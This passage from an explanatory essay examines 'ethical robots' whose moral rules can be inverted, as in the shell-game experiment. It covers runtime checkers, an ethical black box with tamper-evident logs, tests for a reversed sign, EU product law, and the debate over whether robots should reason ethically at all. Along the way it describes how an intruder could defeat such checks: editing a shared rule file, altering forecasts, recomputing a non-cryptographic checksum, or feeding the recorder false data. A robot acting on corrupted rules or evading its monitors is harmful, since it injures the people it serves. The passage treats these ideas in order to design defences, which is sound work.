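Charisi and colleagues note that software testing techniques can also check a system while it runs. For the shell-game robot, a separate program could read the five forecasts and the chosen action, then raise an alarm if another action would have given the player a score at least 0.2 higher.

In the worked example, this program would catch the aggressive robot whichever way the player is heading, because the robot's chosen action gives her a score of 0.08 when she could have had 1.000. It would catch the competitive robot when it ignores a player who is heading for the wrong button, but not when it blocks a winning player, because she still scores 1.000.

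The checker also needs its own copy of the ethical rule. If it reads the same file as the robot's controller, an intruder who inverts the rule in that file changes it for both, and the checker will find no mismatch. Ideally the checker would also make its own forecasts, because an intruder could alter the prediction module to predict that pointing to the wrong button does no harm.

Winfield wrote in 2018 that no technical steps would reduce the risk from a dishonest manufacturer. This seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could require a checker written by somebody else. The checker would keep working after the official test, which is when Volkswagen's software changed the cars' behaviour. The manufacturer would still have to give the checker the robot's real sensor readings and commands, and it might do so only if the law required it.

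### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, to help investigators find out why a robot caused an accident. The box cannot prevent the first accident, though it might deter someone who expects an investigation.

The recorder's value depends on what it records. Charisi and colleagues want it to include the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, which in the shell game would be the five forecasts and their scores. An investigator who saw that the worst forecast for the player had the highest score would soon suspect that someone had reversed the sign of the scores. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) also recommends recording the robot's high-level decisions.

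*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard that requires less. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Most of the fields for what the robot senses and does are optional, including its decisions and the reasons for them. A sample record for a NAO at the Bristol laboratory lists the model, the maker, the operator, a responsible person and the version of the black box, but the draft has no standard field for the version of the robot's ethical rules. Unless the manufacturer added one, the descriptions of the ethical, competitive and aggressive robots would be identical.

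The draft is also weak against tampering. Each record ends with a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the record, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic method. This reveals accidental damage, but someone who deliberately changes a record can simply compute a new checksum. A stronger log would link each record to the one before it:

new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new record)

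H is a cryptographic function, so changing an old record would change every later fingerprint. If someone kept a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the robot, an intruder could not change earlier records unnoticed. The intruder could still disconnect the box or feed it false data from then on. This would be easier if the box were only a software module in the robot's controller, which the draft allows.

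When the box is full, it overwrites its oldest records. The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds. At that rate, a box with room for 400 records would hold about 13 minutes. That may be enough to reconstruct an accident, but not to find out who changed the evaluation rule three weeks earlier. Software changes therefore need a separate log that the robot keeps much longer.

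### When the developer makes the mistake

Suppose a developer types the minus sign by accident. The company approves the program, signs it and sends its fingerprint to the authentication server. Every robot then passes every check, because the checks compare its code with the approved code, and both contain the minus sign. Encryption and fixed settings would also keep people from correcting the mistake.

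Only a test of what the robot does, or of how it scores outcomes, can detect an inverted controller. One useful method is to run each test twice, once with the ethical layer on and once with it off, and compare what happens to the person.

| Version | Person starts out safe | Person starts out heading for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | No worse off with the layer on | Better off |
| Layer not working | No worse off | No better off |
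| Sign reversed | Worse off | No better off |

Testers need both columns because they cannot tell a broken layer from an inverted one using rescues alone. In the shell game, the player is equally likely to start towards either button, so the chance that ten random trials would all be rescues is only 1 in 1,024.

The testers must judge the result by where the person ends up or what she loses, not by the robot's own desirability value, which has the wrong sign. They should also count a missed prize as a loss. The competitive robot would then fail the first column too, because it keeps a winning player from her button.

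More complicated robots must be tested in many more situations. Charisi and colleagues describe methods that generate many varied tests to cover the conditions a robot is likely to meet. They also discuss the "ethical Turing test", which a system passes if its choices are similar enough to an ethicist's on the same dilemmas. An inverted robot would quickly fail this test, but a sound one might also fail if the ethicists disagreed with its designers. A company would have to repeat the tests after every update, since even an update with a valid signature can introduce a mistake.

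### Standards and product law in late 2026

Two voluntary standards and two European laws bear on these protections.

| Document | Date | Closest subject to ethics settings |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots | First edition 2016, revised 2023 | Ethical risks of robots |
| IEEE 7001, an engineering standard on transparency | Published 2022 | Explaining a system's decisions |
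| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Dangerous changes to "settings or rules" |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Unauthorised changes to a product's configuration |

Vanderelst and Winfield hoped that standards such as BS 8611 would encourage manufacturers to behave well. Charisi and colleagues note that the standard's 2016 edition identifies issues designers should consider but does not prescribe a robot's ethical requirements. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. It could help them find out why a robot pointed to the wrong button, but it is not about who may change the robot's rules.

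The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has several requirements that would apply to ethics settings, although none is specifically about them. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. A machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Its design must prevent operators, including people who install, adjust or repair it, from changing its settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations either, which would cover a minus sign that a developer added by mistake.

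However, the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A minus sign that made a robot steer someone into a hole could therefore break these rules, but one that only made them lose money in a shell game would not. A manufacturer might also argue that its robot was safe without the ethical layer, so the layer's rules were not critical for safety.

The regulation also affects the authentication server, because it requires that losing a network connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A care robot that dropped a patient when it lost contact with the server would fail this requirement. Manufacturers must also make it possible to log interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. This log would be much more useful to someone investigating an edited rule than 13 minutes of sensor data, but it is only for showing the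 authorities that the machine complies.

Industry groups asked the EU to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, trade unions opposed this, arguing that remote access was already a known danger under the 2006 rules. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation but did not change its starting date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now come through the Machinery Regulation instead of directly from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them.

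The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements more generally. It does not mention ethics settings either, but it requires manufacturers to protect programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised. This requirement is aimed at intruders and does not stop an owner from choosing a bad setting. The Machinery Regulation would require the manufacturer to prevent that choice if it could injure someone.

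Both laws exclude ordinary cars, which have their own approval rules, including rules on cybersecurity. So neither law covers the worst case that Vanderelst and Winfield describe, a hacked fleet of driverless cars. The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines designed for military or police use, so its protection against corruption would not cover a weapon with Arkin's ethical governor.

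## Whether robots should have explicit ethics at all

In March 2016, three months before the shell-game preprint appeared, Winfield asked in a World Economic Forum video whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are morally compelled to do so. Hutt (2016), in *How to build an ethical robot*, added that driverless cars would soon make an answer necessary. Winfield has since changed his answer from yes to probably not, although he has relied on the same eighteen runs throughout.

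### One experiment, two conclusions

In his August 2016 post on Robohub, Winfield rejected the argument that nobody should build ethical robots because hackers could corrupt them. He thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, and that for driverless cars there might be no choice. His solution was to make a robot's ethics impossible to hack, for example with an authentication server. The abstract of the 2016 preprint was less optimistic and called the problem an "inherent limitation" of ethical robots, which suggests that security can contain the problem but not remove it.

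By February 2018 Winfield no longer saw encryption and authentication as the solution. They were feasible, he wrote, but would probably not deter the most determined hackers, and engineering alone could not guarantee an ethical robot's security. He and Vanderelst also returned to the question from the video and concluded that their findings cast serious doubt on the idea that it would be wrong not to build ethical machines if people can. Winfield had earlier used driverless cars as an example of robots that might need explicit ethics, but he now used them as an example of robots that probably shouldn't have them.

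Winfield changed his premise about security. In 2016 he expected engineers to keep intruders away from the line of code that decides whether the robot helps or harms, so it hardly mattered how easy the line was to edit. Once he no longer expected this, he treated that ease as a reason not to build the robot. The new premise is more realistic, but it doesn't establish his conclusion, since people accept many machines that a determined hacker could get into. He would also have to show that the risk outweighs the benefit, and he estimated neither.

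Winfield's argument shifted again in 2019, from how easily ethical robots can be corrupted to how much harm would follow. In 2018 he had called them uniquely vulnerable because a few rules govern their behaviour. In the 2019 joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues, he calls the few lines of ethical code "a single point of vulnerability" and considers the robots unusually vulnerable because corrupted rules would be so dangerous. The two claims need separate evidence, since a robot can be easy to corrupt but nearly harmless, as the shell-game assistant is.

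Winfield still defends the research as science, because he wants to know whether a computer can model moral behaviour and what machinery it would need. He says the experiments have already shown that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans, but one indecisive e-puck robot with no tie-breaking rule is weak evidence for such a general claim. If ethical robots ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, and then tougher testing and closer regulation than for other robots.

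### Safe robots instead

If explicit ethics adds a danger, the obvious alternative is to leave it out. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) recommend this in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, though mostly for reasons other than hacking. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's input at the time. They examine and reject six reasons that machine ethicists give for building one.

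Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that engineers already know how to make dangerous machines safe. Lawn mowers have guards over the blades, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They also argue that a machine can work in a life-or-death setting without making a moral decision. Their example is Corti, a program that analyses emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. The human operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots said to reason ethically, while academics continue to study them.

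They conclude that ethical reasoning gives a robot no critical or unique function. The possibility of inversion strengthens their case because, if they are right, ethical reasoning has no benefit that could justify even a tiny risk of inversion.

Winfield replied in the joint paper that the moratorium was premature because nobody had started to develop such robots commercially. But a ban on products that don't exist yet would have few drawbacks, and it would be much harder to introduce once companies depended on selling them.

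A bigger difficulty is that a robot can have the same weakness without being called "ethical", as with the costmaps in ordinary navigation software. A company could sell a "safe" robot that predicts when someone is about to fall and catches them. A moratorium on robots that *claim* to reason ethically would not cover it, but someone could still reverse its scores.

### When safety does not settle the choice

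Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, wrote a direct reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They agree that a toaster only has to be safe. But they describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

- Someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would if there were too little medicine for everyone.
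- Safety conflicts with another value, for instance when a patient refuses her medicine.

In such cases they want a robot to make the moral judgement if a human would be too slow or there is another good reason not to ask one.

Robbins has since proposed "envelopment" as a way to avoid many of these situations. A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone with a plate. Driverless cars could have their own zones, with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that this would leave people with more dangerous human drivers everywhere else, and that one car could still break down in front of another.

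A simple ethical car counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if a crash is unavoidable, swerves into the lane with the fewest. Suppose there is one pedestrian in one lane and four in the other, and the car kills everyone in the lane it enters. A car that picked a lane at random would kill 2.5 people on average. The ethical car kills one, which is 1.5 fewer, and an inverted car kills four, which is 1.5 more. Inverted cars would therefore have to be involved in more than half of these crashes before the rule did more harm than good. This result depends on the rule running only when a crash is unavoidable. If the same code could steer the car at any time, an inverted version could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen by steering into the fuller lane.

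Formosa and Ryan also point out that driverless cars could save thousands of lives a year. But the case for giving the cars ethics rests only on the lives that the ethical rule itself would save. These would be far fewer, since few crashes offer a choice of victims.

Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks the law should constrain what a car does in such dilemmas, so that the car needs no moral reasoning of its own. This answers the question of who should decide, but it does little about corruption, because the legal rule would still be code in the car.

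Formosa and Ryan conclude that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing moral machines for some uses. They answer nine objections, including robot slavery and the loss of human moral skills, but none about hacking or corruption. Their argument shows that some robots would benefit from explicit ethics, but not whether the benefit is worth the risk of inversion.

### Corruption with and without ethics

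Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) do weigh that risk in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. If the technique that lets a machine reason morally is also easy to corrupt, they write, this would be "a severe counter-weight" to any reason for pursuing machine ethics. They add that a machine that can explain its decisions in convincing ethical terms might, after corruption, persuade people to accept what it does, a danger that the shell game did not include.

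They also acknowledge that leaving out ethical reasoning won't solve the problem, because many machines without it are corruptible too. They suggest that adding it might even make some systems more resilient. They don't say how, but an intact ethical layer could, for example, veto harmful commands from an intruder who had taken over only the navigation software.

Cave and colleagues ask whether ethical reasoning is a cost-effective way to make a machine behave well, compared with the alternatives. They think ethical reasoning becomes important when ethicists can't write down a fully specific rule and the possible situations are too varied to list. A fixed rule is enough for even an extremely complicated automated factory if the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in.

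By this standard, the Bristol robots hardly needed to reason about ethics, since their designers had written a complete rule for them. The case for explicit ethics is strongest for robots such as one that has to balance a patient's health against her wish to be left alone. The ethics of such robots might not be contained in a single line of code, so the shell game is least informative about them.

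### Ethics within limits

Some machine ethicists would allow robots to reason ethically only within limits. In the joint paper, Susan and Michael Anderson argue that autonomous machines are coming anyway and will act without ethical constraints unless people insist on them. Their care robot continually weighs duties such as reminding a patient about her medicine, respecting her wishes and keeping its own battery charged. But they don't want machines to act alone where people disagree about what is right.

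This limit guards against robots that act on a disputed principle, but it does less against inversion. Nearly everyone agrees that a care robot should not trick a patient into missing her medicine, so the Andersons would let a robot handle reminders alone. An inverted robot could do serious damage in that role.

Poulsen's limits would help more. He wants designers to make a robot safe first, then add ethical decisions that can never override safety. In his example, a self-driving wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering because she values her independence. If she is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks her out and drives itself again. If someone inverted the ethical part, the wheelchair might refuse her the controls whenever she wanted them, which would be cruel, but it still wouldn't run anyone over. Poulsen would not give a surgical robot ethical reasoning at all,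 because it could interfere with the operation.

Like separate limits on force and speed, this protection fails if an intruder can also change the safety part, and it does nothing against bad advice.

### Comparing the harms

Much of this dispute comes down to three quantities. Counting only harm, an ethical layer is worth having if

H > p × X

- H is the harm that the layer prevents in a year.
- p is the probability that someone inverts it during the year.
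- X is the extra harm that an inverted layer would do, beyond what the same intruder could do with a robot that had no ethical layer.

Nobody has measured any of these, so this example uses invented numbers. Ethical layers in 10,000 care robots prevent 20 serious injuries a year. Each year there is a 1% chance that a hacker takes over all the robots. Without ethical layers, the hacked robots would injure 200 people before somebody stopped them. With inverted layers, they would injure 1,000. X is therefore 800, and p × X is 8 injuries a year. The layers prevent 20, so having them means an average of 12 fewer injuries a year.

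| Invented case | H | p | X | p × X | Injuries prevented, on balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 1% | 800 | 8 | 12 |
| Inversion less likely | 20 | 0.1% | 800 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| Inversion more likely | 20 | 10% | 800 | 80 | −60 |
| More likely, but separate safety limits reduce the extra harm | 20 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| More likely, but hacked ordinary robots do just as much harm | 20 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
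| Robots rarely need the layer | 0.5 | 1% | 800 | 8 | −7.5 |

The layer stops being worthwhile when p exceeds H divided by X, which is 2.5% in the starting case. Researchers could estimate H fairly well by running robots with the layer on and off. They could at least estimate an upper limit for X from the number of people within reach and the time it would take to shut the robots down. They have almost no evidence about p, and 0.1% and 10% are both defensible guesses. Those guesses fall on either side of 2.5%, so in this example the probability of inversion decides whether the layer is worthwhile. Designers may never know p accurately, but they can make it matter less by reducing X, as Poulsen's safety-first design would.

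The formula leaves out the protection that people lose while the layer is inverted, which here comes to only 0.2 injuries a year. It also assumes that intruders are equally likely to corrupt both kinds of robot. If ethical reasoning did make robots more resilient, as Cave and colleagues think possible, the risk might be 0.5% with the layer and 1% without it. Hacking would then cause an average of 5 injuries a year with the layer and 2 without, so the layer would add 3 a year instead of 8. If a developer's sign error inverted the layer, all 1,000 injuries would count against it unless someone noticed the mistake sooner, because an ordinary robot would not have been hacked in that case.

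An average also doesn't show how the injuries are distributed over time. In the starting case, most years have no attack, but a year with one has 800 extra injuries. If hackers instead attacked robots one at a time, and each robot had a 1% chance of being attacked each year, the average would still be 8 extra injuries a year, but they would be spread over many years. A regulator could reasonably accept the second risk but not the first.

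Winfield's doubts are most convincing for a driverless car whose ethical layer can take over the steering at any time. H is small because the car rarely faces a moral dilemma, and X could be very large because one update reaches the whole fleet. The doubts are less convincing for a slow care robot with separate limits on its force and speed, which might use its ethical layer every day.

### Machine ethicists in 2025 and 2026

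Winfield called his June 2025 keynote at Cranfield University "How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't". In it, he described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community and thought ethical robots were unlikely to come into real use for some years. He considered the ethics of making and using robots a much more pressing concern. The following March, he discussed new standards for ethics and transparency in robotics on a podcast, Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

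Other researchers are still trying to build ethical machines. Tennant (2026) argued in *Between Rules and Reasoning*, a January talk at a machine ethics workshop, that neither learning from data nor rigid formal rules had succeeded alone. She proposed combining the two by using reinforcement learning to make language-model agents take on moral goals as well as follow rules.

A group that favours formal methods met in Manchester in November for the third International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots. The organisers wanted to examine how to specify, implement and validate ethical reasoning (FEAR, 2026). *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) describes the tutorial held the day before. Louise Dennis, the programme chair, said that only about five people attended the first workshop and that it had since grown into a lively community.

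The speakers disagreed about where to start. Malcolm Brown, a theologian, asked whether people want AI to be more like a human or to treat them in a way that lets them be fully human. Radu Calinescu of the University of York presented a method for turning people's social, legal and other expectations of a machine into precise rules that software can check.

Marcus Pivato, from the Centre d'Économie de la Sorbonne, discussed what to do when nobody knows which moral theory is right. One proposal treats the theories as voters and adds up the points they give each action. A robot that used this method could still choose the helpful action after someone reversed one theory's ranking. Suppose three theories each give 2 points to helping a person, 1 to doing nothing and 0 to misleading her. Helping wins with 6 points, and if one theory's ranking is reversed, it still wins with 4 points, against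 3 for doing nothing and 2 for misleading. To make misleading win, an attacker would have to reverse two of the three theories, or change the line of code that picks the highest total so that it picks the lowest.
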